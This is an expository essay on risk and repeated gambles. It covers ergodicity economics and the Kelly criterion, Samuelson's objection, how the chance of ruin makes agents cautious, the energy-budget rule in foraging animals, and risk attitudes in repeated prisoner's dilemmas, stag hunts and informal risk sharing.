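According to this argument, expected values matter to a person only when they equal what the person will experience over time, or when many people pool their results. For example, suppose three players each toss their own coin, which multiplies their wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, and share their wealth equally after every round. They typically gain about 1.6% a round, though each would typically lose 5.1% alone. A lineage whose members toss separate coins is in a similar position. A person without such partners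 has only one history, so the 5% average gain doesn't predict what will happen to them.

Peters and Gell-Mann therefore propose that a rational individual maximises the growth of wealth over time. To evaluate a gamble, we first specify how its results combine with those of later gambles, then find the function of wealth whose changes are ergodic. We choose the option with the highest expected change in that function per unit of time. If gains add up, the function is linear and the individual should be risk-neutral. If they compound, the function is the logarithm and the individual should follow the Kelly criterion.

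Bernoulli also used the logarithm as his utility function, but he justified it by arguing that an extra ducat does more good to a poor man than to a rich one. In ergodicity economics, the logarithm follows from the way wealth grows, so we don't need to know anything about the agent's psychology. Peters (2011) notes that Kelly found utility "too general to shed any light on the specific problems" he was considering.

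In this theory, a single toss has no correct evaluation unless we specify what follows it. Peters and Gell-Mann think a gamble would be truly one-off only if the player died right after the toss. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025), which extends the approach to games, therefore defines a gamble as a set of payoffs and probabilities together with a duration.

Ergodicity economics differs from the view that everyone has logarithmic utility. An agent with logarithmic utility and $100 refuses a single coin toss to win $50 or lose $40. A growth-maximising agent refuses it if the results will compound but accepts it if they will add up. When choosing between gambles with the same mean, the growth-maximising agent is indifferent if the results add up and prefers the safer one if they compound. VUB's *the brussels experiment* tests both predictions in the laboratory.

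Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend the account to other ways wealth can change. Suppose each round raises or lowers the square root of an agent's wealth by 1, with even odds. Someone with $100 moves to $121 or $81, and someone with $10,000 moves to $10,201 or $9,801. Average wealth rises by $1 a round, but the square root has no trend. An agent that maximises growth in this setting chooses like one with square-root utility.

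They also show the reverse, that any utility function with a sufficiently smooth inverse is the right one for some way wealth could change. If they are right, risk aversion is entirely instrumental, because agents all want more wealth in the long run and differ in caution only because their circumstances differ. Peters and Adamou suggest that a worker with wages and no savings faces roughly additive changes in wealth, while someone with a lot of invested capital faces multiplicative ones.

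### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson criticised growth maximisation in papers published in 1971, 1974 (with the economist Robert Merton) and 1979. He accepted that the Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up ahead, but denied that this gives every rational agent a reason to bet the same way.

An agent that wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything on the 1.5/0.6 coin in every round, whether it plays once or a thousand times. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth in each of n rounds, its expected wealth is (1 + 0.05f)ⁿ times its starting wealth, which is highest at f = 1 for every n. After a thousand rounds of staking everything, the agent will very probably have almost nothing left. Its expected wealth still rises with the number of rounds because the size of a large win grows faster than its probability falls.

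Other agents may have constant relative risk aversion γ, with utility w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln w if γ = 1. For a fixed stake and independent rounds,

E[Wₙ^(1−γ)] = W₀^(1−γ) × (E[R^(1−γ)])ⁿ,

where R is the factor for one round. Raising a number to the nth power does not change which stake is best, so the agent stakes the same fraction for every n. Nor would it gain by changing its stake along the way. The best stake in the last round doesn't depend on how much wealth the agent then has, so the same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first.

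For this coin, the best stake satisfies

[(1 + 0.5f) / (1 − 0.4f)]^γ = 1.25,

unless γ is below about 0.24, in which case the agent stakes everything. The results after 100 rounds, as multiples of starting wealth, are:

| Agent | γ | Stake each round | Mean | Median | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0 | 100% | 131.5 | 0.005 | 14% |
| Square-root utility | ½ | 50% | 11.8 | 1 | 46% |
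| Logarithmic utility | 1 | 25% | 3.5 | 1.86 | 69% |
| Utility −1/w | 2 | 12.5% | 1.9 | 1.59 | 82% |

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, gives the corresponding result for an investor who divides money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with average return μ and volatility σ. The best share in the risky asset is (μ − r)/(γσ²). If the risky asset returns five percentage points more on average and has a volatility of 20%, an investor with γ = 2 should put 62.5% in it, whether they will need the money in one year or forty. Growth maximisation gives the same formula with γ fixed at 1.

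Merton and Samuelson thought writers had wrongly inferred from the law of large numbers that logarithmic utility could replace any other over a long enough series. The table shows why it can't. The square-root agent will very probably fall behind the Kelly bettor, but the rare occasions when it gets far ahead give it a higher expected utility than Kelly betting would. The agent with utility −1/w gives more weight to bad runs, so it bets less. Its probability of having lost more than half its wealth after 100 rounds is about 1.8%, compared with 14% for the Kelly bettor.

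The length of play does make a difference to some agents. If an agent's relative risk aversion varies with its wealth, a longer series can shift its stake, though not generally towards Kelly's 25%.

The length of play also matters to Buchak's agent with linear utility and r(p) = p², but compounding can make this agent less cautious. It stakes nothing on a single toss, because it gives the better result a weight of only one quarter. If it commits in advance to staking the same fraction of its wealth in every round, that fraction is roughly a third for 100 rounds and approaches one half as the series gets longer.

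The argument from compounding to caution therefore needs a further aim, such as maximizing long-run growth or median wealth. Among fixed stakes on this coin, 25% gives the highest median after any even number of rounds, so an agent that maximizes median wealth doesn't need the series to be infinite. But such an agent ignores how badly the unluckier half of its possible histories turn out, which few people would want to do.

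The best stake is different for players with other aims. A player who only wants to be ahead after 100 rounds should stake very little, because staking 1% of their wealth each round gives them an 86% chance of being ahead. A player who must turn $100 into at least $1,000 has a 14% chance if they stake half their wealth each round, but only a 7% chance if they stake 25%.

In *A resource theory of gambling*, Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) give a general treatment of such cases, in which a gambler has a finite number of rounds and trades the size of a target return against the probability of reaching it. They find that the best strategies are those that maximise expected utility for agents with constant relative risk aversion, and they present this as resolving the tension between Kelly and Samuelson. The result shows which aims justify which stakes, but the gambler must still decide how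 much of the return to give up for a better chance of success, a choice Samuelson attributed to the agent's utility function.

### The dispute between economists and Peters's group

Peters (2011) answers one of Samuelson's objections, that a time average assumes infinite play. He concedes that nobody plays forever, but points out that a person can at least play many rounds, whereas there is only one world to average over. Put provocatively, he writes, the usual average over outcomes assumes infinitely many parallel universes.

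*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) replies that expected utility theory makes no such assumption. The weighted average it uses need not be an amount that anyone receives, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms involve no average over people or time. The economists are right on this point. Peters can criticise the axioms or an agent's utility function, but the theory doesn't contain a hidden mistake about ergodicity.

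Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which growth seems the wrong thing to maximise. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves them with far less than a cent. In each round, the second multiplies their wealth by 10 with a probability of 0.9999 and by 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ otherwise. More than 99.9% of the time, it leaves them with $10 million. The first process has the higher average growth rate because the logarithm weights the unlikely disaster so heavily, but practically everyone would choose the second.

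The example is a strong objection to applying the growth rate to three rounds. It doesn't refute the claim about the long run, because over more than about 6,900 rounds the second process will probably lead to at least one disaster. The example is an equal problem for one kind of expected utility theory, since an agent with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would also choose to be left with less than a cent. Peters (2020) published a reply in the same journal.

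Doctor and colleagues raise the more practical objection that people care about much more than their final wealth. For example, people want to avoid large temporary drops in income and to spend more while they are raising children. Toda asks what ergodicity economics would advise someone who earns an income when young and middle-aged, consumes some of it and invests the rest for retirement. Standard theory can answer once we specify the person's utility, income and returns. Toda sees no answer from Peters's side and concludes that ergodicity economics is pseudoscience because it isn't falsifiable.

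That verdict goes too far, since Toda himself derives a testable prediction from the theory, that investors put (μ − r)/σ² of their wealth in the risky asset. In a version of their paper dated September 2026, Peters and Adamou offer another prediction, that if wealth changes in a different way, people should behave as if they had a different utility function.

Toda's question about spending is harder to answer. Peters and Adamou define the better of two options as the one that will almost certainly have led to more wealth after enough time. If two people start with $100, and one stakes 25% of their wealth on the coin each round while the other earns a steady $5 a round, the first typically overtakes the second after about 535 rounds. The coin is therefore better by this definition, and it would still be better if the wage were $5,000 a round, because exponential growth eventually overtakes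 any steady income. But someone who has to live on the money in the meantime could reasonably take the wage.

Matthew Ford and John Kay raised a related objection in 2023. They argued that ergodicity economics avoids the central problem of decisions under uncertainty because it applies only where no measurable uncertainty is left. In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023), Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, including Peters and Adamou, accept that this criticism would be justified if Ford and Kay had understood the theory correctly, but deny that they have.

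Yet the 2026 version describes growth maximisation as a preference for more wealth over less where time reduces uncertainty, and notes that the randomness vanishes only in an infinitely long series. In a finite series, agents who both prefer more wealth to less can still disagree about how much risk to take, so the objection still applies to any ordinary lifetime.

Peters and Adamou also make a stronger claim, that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". They say such agents are certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function is the one the dynamics require. This is false for the coin. The agent with utility −1/w stakes 12.5%, and with probability 1 its wealth and utility both rise in the long run, though more slowly than if it followed Kelly. Only agents with relative risk aversion below ½ stake enough to make a long-run loss certain, because they value the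 small chance of a very large gain.

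## How the chance of ruin makes a risk-neutral agent cautious

An agent that maximizes expected wealth bets everything on each flip of a favorable coin when gains and losses compound, no matter how many rounds it plays. It can still have a reason to be cautious if a loss would shut it out of later opportunities. This reason applies even if the agent values each further gain equally, has no risk function and doesn't care about typical results.

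### What a chip is worth before the game ends

Suppose an agent wants to maximize its expected number of chips at the end of a game. In each round it can stake at most one chip, at even money, with a 60% chance of winning. It can't play without chips. Before the first round, it chooses between one chip for certain and a fair coin toss for two chips or none.

We can find the better option by working backwards. When no rounds remain, both options are worth one chip on average, so the agent is indifferent. With one round left, an agent with one chip stakes it and has two chips 60% of the time, so the chip is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. An agent with two chips stakes one and ends with three or one, which is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. The coin toss gives the agent two chips half the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth half of 2.2, or 1.1.

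With two rounds left, we repeat the calculation using these values. One chip has a 60% chance of becoming two, which are worth 2.2 with one round left, so it is worth 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32. Repeating the calculation once more gives the values for three rounds.

| Rounds to come | One chip | Two chips | Coin toss for 0 or 2 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
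| 3 | 1.44 | 2.568 | 1.284 |

Continuation value is the value a state has because of the choices it leaves open later. With three rounds left, one chip has a continuation value of 0.44 on top of the chip itself. Two chips have a continuation value of 0.568, so the second chip adds only 0.128. The agent values all chips equally at the end of the game, but during the game its first chip is worth more than its second because the first chip lets it play.

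Each round the agent plays adds 0.2 chips on average. With three rounds to come, it will play an average of 2.2 rounds if it takes the sure chip and 1.42 if it takes the coin toss. The extra rounds account for the whole difference between finishing with 1.44 chips on average and finishing with 1.284. The agent would even turn down a 56% chance of two chips for the sure chip, although the gamble pays 1.12 chips on average.

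The caution fades as the agent gets further from ruin. Suppose it can keep what it has or take a fair toss to win or lose one chip, with three rounds still to come. Taking the toss reduces its expected final total by 0.156 chips if it has one chip, 0.048 if it has two, and 0.016 if it has three. With four chips it is indifferent, because it can still play all three rounds even if it loses the toss. An economist who saw only these choices might fit a concave utility curve with decreasing absolute risk aversion.

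The agent's caution depends on both favorable later rounds and a limit on stakes. If the agent won the later rounds only half the time, it would lose nothing by being unable to play them. If it could stake all its chips, it would do so in every round, and each chip would be worth 1.2³ = 1.728 with three rounds to come. Two chips would then be worth exactly twice as much as one, so the agent would be indifferent between the sure chip and the coin toss, even though a loss would still end play.

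The chance of ruin makes a risk-neutral agent cautious only if its opportunities grow proportionally less than its resources. A driver who gambles away his only taxi loses a season's fares, but winning a second taxi would not double his fares, because he can't drive both at once.

### A floor under compounding wealth

In *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026), Zhang, Xing and colleagues consider ruin when gains compound. An agent chooses once what fraction of its wealth to stake in every round. If its wealth falls to a floor or below, play ends and the agent keeps a smaller residual amount. The agent maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth, so without the floor it would stake the Kelly fraction.

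Zhang and colleagues prove that in a continuous-time version of the model, the best stake is strictly below the Kelly fraction whenever the bet is favorable and wealth could reach the floor in the time available. This holds for any residual below the floor and any length of play. Growth peaks at the Kelly fraction, so a slightly smaller stake reduces growth very little. It also lowers the chance of hitting the floor, where the agent loses part of its wealth and all its later growth.

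The chance of ruin can make a risk-neutral agent very cautious. In the main numerical example, the agent makes 50 even-money bets, each with a 55% chance of winning. If its wealth falls to the floor of $100, it keeps only $10. When it has $105, its best stake is less than 0.3% of its wealth, compared with a Kelly fraction of 10%.

An observer who didn't know about the floor would attribute such a small stake to the agent's preferences about risk. An agent with constant relative risk aversion and no floor would need a coefficient above 30 to stake so little, while this agent's utility function has a coefficient of 1. Two agents with the same utility function could therefore seem to have very different attitudes to risk because one is closer to the floor.

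The best stake at first falls as the game gets longer, because more rounds give wealth more chances to reach the floor. But the drop from the floor to the residual is a one-off loss, and over thousands of rounds it becomes small compared with the growth the agent stands to lose. If the drop is large enough, the best stake therefore eventually rises again, though it never returns to the Kelly fraction. In the long-run limit, it is about 6.8% for an agent whose wealth is 2.7 times the floor and 8.3% for one at 7.4 times the floor.

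The agent in this model is already cautious because it has logarithmic utility, and the floor makes it more cautious. The floor would not make a risk-neutral agent cautious. With $105 and one round to play, staking everything gives a 55% chance of $210 and otherwise leaves $10, for an average of $120. The largest stake that keeps the agent above the floor gives an average of about $105.50. A risk-neutral agent that can stake everything will do so, for the same reason as in the chip game without a limit on stakes.

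The floor can also encourage risk. In the version with separate rounds, a single loss can take wealth past the floor. Suppose an agent has $105, the floor is $100, and the agent keeps a residual of $90 if it hits the floor. If it stakes 22% and loses, its wealth would drop to about $82, but it receives $90 instead. Zhang and colleagues find that in a narrow range of cases like this, where the agent is near the floor and the residual is high, the best stake is above the Kelly fraction.

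### Thresholds and hungry birds

A small change to the chip game makes the risk-neutral agent prefer the coin toss. Suppose an agent needs two chips to enter a round but still stakes only one. With one round to come, a single chip is worth 1 because the agent can't use it, while the coin toss is worth ½ × 2.2 = 1.1. Ruin is no longer a reason to avoid the gamble, since the safe option also leaves the agent unable to play.

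Biologists have studied a similar problem in small birds that must store enough energy by dusk to survive a winter night. In 1981, the biologist David Stephens proposed the energy-budget rule for a bird choosing between two food sources with the same average yield, one more variable than the other. Under this rule, the bird should choose the steadier source if it expects to have enough energy by dusk, and the more variable source if it expects to fall short.

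Suppose the bird's reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 unit if it uses the steady source and 2 units if it uses the variable one. If its expected reserves are 1 unit below the threshold for survival, it survives 16% of the time with the steady source and 31% with the variable one. If they are 1 unit above, it survives 84% of the time with the steady source and 69% with the variable one.

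The best-known experiments used yellow-eyed juncos, a small North American bird. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes a 1990 experiment in which Thomas Caraco and colleagues offered juncos two feeding stations. One always gave four seeds per visit, and the other gave one or seven with equal probability. The birds preferred the variable station at 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm, and the steady one at 19°C.

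Caraco's earlier experiments, which launched this field in 1980, found the same reversal but had a flaw. To control how fast the birds gained energy, the experimenters made them wait longer after larger rewards. The variable station therefore varied the wait as well as the number of seeds, and animals almost always prefer a variable wait to a fixed one with the same average. The 1990 experiment avoided this problem by using temperature instead.

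Later evidence has been less favorable. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 19 studies that changed animals' energy budgets and varied the amount of food. Fourteen found some shift in the predicted direction, but only eight found a full switch from avoiding risk to seeking it. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the true failure rate was higher, because negative results are harder to publish. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a later count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch.

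Some animals have done the opposite. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice chose a steady and a variable source of sugar equally often, while mice deprived of food or water avoided the variable one. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* partly supports the rule. Rats avoided risky patches when travel between patches was quick, but were indifferent when travel took longer, which made food harder to get.

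A defender of the rule can reply that hunger in a laboratory differs from expecting to starve by morning. Houston and Rosenström point out that low reserves alone do not make gambling the best policy. If an animal has to survive many days, reserves above tonight's threshold are useful tomorrow, so each extra unit of energy still adds value, but less than the one before. The simple rule instead treats all reserves above the threshold as equally good.

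The rule also predicts that a bird will never switch from the variable option to the steady one after a loss, because the loss leaves it even further behind. Yet monkeys and people often repeat a gamble after winning and abandon it after losing. The rule identifies the better choice under its assumptions, but animals' behavior gives little reason to think they generally follow it.

Real animals must also reproduce. Houston and Rosenström give an example in which death is worth 0, survival alone is worth 5, and survival with enough energy to breed is worth 7. A safe option that guarantees survival alone is worth 5. A moderately variable option with an even chance of survival alone or breeding is worth 6. A highly variable option with an even chance of death or breeding is worth only 3.5. The best choice therefore has an intermediate amount of risk, and rufous hummingbirds preferred such a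 choice in one experiment.

### Second chances and lessons

Future options can make an agent bolder by reducing the loss from a bad result. Whitmeyer (2026), in *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow*, considers an investor who maximises expected logarithmic growth and may exchange an asset's return for an outside option after seeing that return. He proves that if the outside option is independent of the asset's return and might be worth very little, having the option never makes the investor hold less of the risky asset.

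The Kelly fraction is 25% for the coin that multiplies a stake by 1.5 or 0.6. If an outside option lets the investor exchange a return of 0.6 for 0.8 half the time, and is worth almost nothing otherwise, the best stake rises to 62.5%. The stake rises because the option can improve the coin's losing result but adds nothing to cash, which already returns 1.

The freedom to refuse later gambles can have a similar effect. *Repeated Optional Gambles and Risk Aversion* finds that an agent is always more willing to gamble today if it will be offered more gambles of the same kind and may decline them. This need not be true if the later gambles differ from today's. The agent can decide whether to continue after seeing whether it has won or lost, as in Whelan's example of an agent with $390. In the chip game, a loss takes that choice away, so later rounds make the agent more cautious.

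An agent can also learn from one gamble whether to take later ones. In another constructed example, a coin is equally likely to win 80% or 20% of the time, and the agent sees the result of a toss only if it stakes a chip. The first toss is an even bet, with no average gain. But a win raises the chance of winning the next toss to 68%, which makes a one-chip bet worth 0.36 chips on average. If ten more tosses follow, the agent can play them all after a win, for an average gain of 3.6 chips, and stop after a loss. Since the first toss wins half the time, it is worth at least 1.8 chips on average.

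*Repeated Gambles, Learning, and Risk Aversion* (McCardle and Winkler, 1992) shows that learning of this kind can lead even agents with ordinary risk-averse utility functions to take large risks at first. It can also create a jump in value between losing and winning the first bet. If the first stake in the coin example were only a penny, winning would still be worth at least 3.6 chips more than losing, because of what the result reveals about the coin.

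A gamble that stays unresolved can have the opposite effect, because the agent has to make other choices before it learns the result. The LessWrong post *Is risk aversion really irrational ?* (kilobug, 2012) gives an example. An agent has nine paperclips, and its utility is the square root of the number it owns. It can either take seven more for certain or toss a coin to win 18 more or none. It will then be able to give up nine paperclips for a 20% chance of winning 100.

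If the agent learns the result of the coin toss before the second offer, it should take the toss. It can then accept the second offer if it won and decline if it lost, for an expected utility of about 4.28, compared with 4.19 if it first takes the seven paperclips. If the odds and prizes are the same but it has to answer the second offer before the coin lands, the toss gives at most 4.10, so it should take the seven paperclips.

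This agent has concave utility, but a reader's comment on kilobug's post gives an example that doesn't depend on concave utility. Someone who likes soup and steak equally may still prefer being sure of either one to a random choice between them, because she then knows whether to fetch a spoon or a knife.

### Resources and final outcomes

Continuation value can explain caution only about things that affect what an agent can do later. In the chip game, the agent is indifferent between the sure chip and the coin toss when no rounds remain. It would also be indifferent before the first round if the chips were locked in a box until the end and the agent had another chip to play with. If an agent still preferred the sure chip, its caution would have some other cause.

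Money is hard to use in such a test because people can nearly always save or invest it. Someone who prefers $50 to a coin toss for $100 may want to keep later opportunities open, even if she has no specific ones in mind. Coffee that she must drink at once is a better test, if drinking it makes no difference to the rest of her day. If she values a second cup as much as the first and still prefers one cup for certain to a coin toss for two or none, continuation value can't explain her choice.

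The chance of ruin can't explain caution in Zhao's avalanche example either. A rescuer who saves four hikers for certain, instead of taking an even chance of saving all ten, doesn't need those four survivors to be able to attempt another rescue. Their lives are the final outcome she cares about. Her caution must come from how she values different numbers of lives, or from her attitude to risk itself.

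In *The two faces of risk*, the philosopher Bengt Autzen (2023) draws a related distinction between risk as spread and risk as the possibility of harm, and applies it to the energy-budget rule. A bird that chooses the variable food source on a cold evening seeks spread in its food, but does so to minimise its chance of death. Autzen observes that economists usually take preferences about spread as given, while foraging theory derives them from an animal's chance of dying.

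If only survival matters, the derivation works for any attitude to risk. There are only two final outcomes, and any bird that prefers living to dying should choose the option with the higher chance of living. This is true whether it maximises expected utility or follows Buchak's theory with a risk function that always rises with probability. So even if a bird follows the rule perfectly, we can't tell from this whether it would be cautious when more than two final outcomes are possible.

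## Repeated play with other agents

An agent with plenty of resources can still lose later opportunities because other agents may refuse to deal with it. A supplier that misses one delivery may have enough stock for the next ten, but it will lose those sales if the customer switches to another supplier.

### When bad luck looks like bad faith

Game theorists study such cases with repeated games, in which the same players meet over many rounds and can respond to what happened before. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

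The discount factor is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later, relative to the same payoff now. It is below 1 if the player is impatient or the game may end before the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round from now on is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

Later rounds can make cooperation worthwhile because players can punish defection. A player using the Grim strategy cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Defecting against Grim earns 5 now and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + 9 = 14, while cooperating earns 30. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the general condition for Grim to sustain cooperation, which is that the discount factor must be at least g/(1 + g), where g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation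 over mutual defection. Here g is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so a discount factor of ½ is enough.

Now suppose a cooperating player can do its part by a sure method or by a gamble with the same average payoff this round. The partner sees only the result, and 10% of the time the gamble's result looks like defection. If the partner plays Grim, a misunderstanding reduces the player's payoff from 3 to 1 in every later round, a loss of 0.9 × (30 − 10) = 18. A 10% chance of this is an average loss of 1.8, so a risk-neutral player will choose the sure method unless the gamble's average payoff this round is at least 1.8 higher. Gambling in every round would reduce the value of the whole relationship from 30 to about 20.5.

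The player's caution follows from the payoffs and the partner's strategy, without any prior dislike of risk. The player is avoiding the appearance of defection rather than the spread of outcomes. It would be indifferent between the methods if the partner could see which one it chose, and the same reasoning would lead it to gamble if the sure method were the one that looked like defection.

The loss from the gamble also depends on how long the partner punishes defection, and Grim punishes for longer than it needs to. A defector would lose 1.8 from one round of punishment, which is less than the 2 it gains by defecting. It would lose 3.42 from two rounds, which is enough to deter it. With a partner who punishes for two rounds and then forgives, the loss from the gamble is only about 0.34.

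Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette in which players saw only a noisy signal of each other's choices. In theory, more noise lowers the highest payoff players can sustain, and in the laboratory both cooperation and earnings fell as noise increased. The players couldn't choose how noisy the signal was, so the experiment confirms that misunderstandings reduce earnings but doesn't test whether people become more cautious to avoid them.

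### Doubt about a partner

A player may also choose a safe action because it doesn't know what its partner will do. In the stag hunt, two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag, which takes both of them, or hare, which each can catch alone. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, used these payoffs in one of their games:

| Own choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
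|---|---|---|
| Stag | 90 | 20 |
| Hare | 65 | 60 |

Each hunter should hunt whichever animal they expect the other to hunt. Both would prefer that they both hunt stag, but a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to hunt either animal has an expected payoff of 55 from stag and 62.5 from hare. Hare is therefore risk dominant, a term the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used for the action that is the better reply when the partner is equally likely to choose either one.

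Despite the name, risk dominance assumes a risk-neutral player, who chooses hare because it pays more on average given doubt about the partner. Stag pays more on average once the chance that the partner will hunt stag exceeds about 62%. At that threshold, both actions pay about 63 on average, but stag's payoffs vary much more. An agent with square-root utility would need to be about 70% sure of its partner before choosing stag. Its risk aversion therefore changes its choice in this game only if its confidence in the partner is between about 62% and 70%.

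Repeated play makes hunting stag more attractive. Suppose two hunters meet for ten rounds, and the partner either always hunts hare or hunts stag until the other hunter chooses hare. A hunter who tries stag alone loses 40 once and can then switch to hare. If the partner does hunt stag, the hunter gets 900 over the ten rounds, compared with 605 if it starts with hare and the partner stops hunting stag. The hunter should try stag if it thinks the partner is at least 12% likely to cooperate.

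The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same structure if each player chooses between Grim and always defecting. With the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.9, Grim is the better choice if there is at least a 6% chance that the partner also plays it. So repeated play can make a risk-neutral agent avoid gambles that a partner may misread, while also making it more willing to risk cooperating with that partner.

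People respond to doubt about whether a partner will cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on 2,415 subjects, who played several repeated games that ended at random. In the seventh game, 56% of subjects cooperated in the opening round if cooperation was risk dominant, and 16% if it was not. In one version, a player needed to be only about 5% sure that the partner was playing Grim for cooperation to be worthwhile, and 86% cooperated. In another, a player needed to be 80% sure, and at most 5% cooperated.

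The payoff for cooperating while the other player defects does not affect whether Grim can sustain cooperation, because two Grim players never receive it. Yet *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports that raising this payoff increased cooperation, whether or not players could communicate. This makes sense if players worry that their partner might defect.

How quickly an agent gives up on a partner may also matter. In *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), simulated agents that didn't know the payoffs of a repeated stag hunt settled on stag when they learned slowly from experience and were prone to mistakes.

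### Do cautious people cooperate less?

Doubt about a partner can explain caution in a risk-neutral player, but real players may also dislike risk. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim separated the two explanations by varying how they paid people. Points from the stag hunt were worth money in one treatment and were percentage chances of winning $35 in the other. The second treatment has only two final outcomes, as with the birds that care only about survival, so a person's attitude to risk should not affect their choices.

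The second treatment, which paid subjects in chances of winning a prize, made almost no difference to how often they hunted stag. If people hunted hare because they disliked risking money, it should have made them hunt stag more often. The experiment had 140 subjects, who played 16 different stag hunts in each of 15 periods. The two treatments differed significantly in three of the 16 games in the first period and in none by the last. Data on 970 subjects from eight earlier experiments, three of which had paid in chances, also showed no consistent difference between the two payment methods.

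In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, risk aversion can give a player more reason to cooperate with a partner it trusts and less reason to cooperate with one it doubts. Suppose a player applies square-root utility to each round's payoff in the example above. Defecting for a payoff of 5 is then less tempting, so Grim can sustain cooperation at a discount factor of 0.41 instead of 0.50. But getting nothing as the only cooperator is relatively worse, so cooperation becomes risk dominant only at 0.67 instead of 0.60.

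The evidence is mixed, as we would expect from this calculation. *Accounting for risk aversion in repeated prisoners' dilemma games* (Sabater-Grande and Georgantzis, 2002) measured people's risk aversion through choices between lotteries and used the results to sort them into three groups. Each person then played one repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner from their own group, without knowing how the groups had been formed. The game had 15 rounds with shrinking payoffs, and then a 14/15 chance of each further round. The more risk-averse people cooperated less.

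Two experiments at the University of Bonn found the opposite when conditions favored cooperation. In the first, 96 students cooperated in about 70% of their choices, and the more risk-averse students cooperated slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). The second had 73 students and two sets of payoffs. When the payoffs encouraged cooperation, 80% of choices were cooperative and the correlation with risk aversion was 0.41, compared with 28% and −0.03 when the payoffs discouraged it. In the favorable conditions, risk aversion predicted cooperation only when a player expected the partner to cooperate. The samples were small, but the pattern fits the idea that a cautious player who trusts their partner worries mainly about retaliation.

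*The effect of nonlinear utility on behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas* (2010) distinguishes risk aversion from concave utility, in which each further gain is worth less to a person than the last. Its theoretical analysis predicts that both should help sustain cooperation. In the experiment, risk aversion promoted cooperation, but there was no evidence that concave utility did. If this result is right, concave utility can't fully explain why risk-averse people cooperated more.

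Dal Bó and Fréchette cite three later papers that found no robust link between risk aversion and cooperation. They conclude that there is no robust evidence of a systematic effect when cooperation can be an equilibrium. They also describe an experiment that paid some people for every round and others only for the last. People behaved similarly under both methods, even though the methods create different incentives for a risk-averse player and the same incentives for a risk-neutral one.

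A person's choice in a stag hunt predicts cooperation better. In *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) find that people who choose stag are significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated games. They suggest that these people are less susceptible to doubt about what others will do. This trait seems to differ from risk aversion about money, since paying people in chances to win a prize hardly changed how often they chose stag. In a pilot study, *Behavioral Determinants of Play in a Stag-Hunt Coordination Game*, Kos (2012) found that none of the common measures of risk attitude explained people's first choice in a repeated stag hunt.

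### Sharing risks without contracts

Risk aversion matters more clearly when agents insure each other. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity Without Commitment*, model two self-interested households with independent incomes and no way to enforce a contract. A household that has a good year helps the other voluntarily, because it may need help later.

Suppose two farmers each have an even chance of harvesting 2 units or nothing every year, independently of each other, and each has square-root utility. Alone, each farmer values her harvest at half a unit, like the square-root agent with the coin. If they always share equally, each gets nothing a quarter of the time, 1 unit half the time and 2 units a quarter of the time. Each still averages 1 unit, but her expected utility rises from 0.71 to 0.85, equivalent to about 0.73 units for certain.

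Sharing is hardest to sustain when one farmer has 2 units and the other has none. Giving away a unit lowers the lucky farmer's utility by 0.41 this year, and continued sharing raises it by about 0.15 in each later year. If refusing would end the arrangement for good, she should share as long as her discount factor is at least 0.74. If it is 0.7, the farmers can still sustain a gift of up to about 0.84 units. *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment* (Charness and Genicot, 2008) was the first laboratory study of risk sharing without commitment, and its design was based on this limit on the size of gifts.

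Risk-neutral farmers would gain nothing from sharing, so they would keep their harvests however patient they were. Farmers with fourth-root utility, who are more risk averse, could sustain equal sharing at a discount factor of only 0.48. Repeated dealing makes the promise to share credible, but the farmers need some other reason to want a less variable income.

Danger to an agent's future can be that reason. In the chip game, a risk-neutral agent with three rounds to come valued a coin toss for 0 or 2 chips at 1.284. If two such agents agreed to share their chips equally after tossing, each would expect 1.362, because each would be less likely to be left unable to play. The economist Marcel Fafchamps argues that informal solidarity tends to emerge where survival is very uncertain without mutual insurance.

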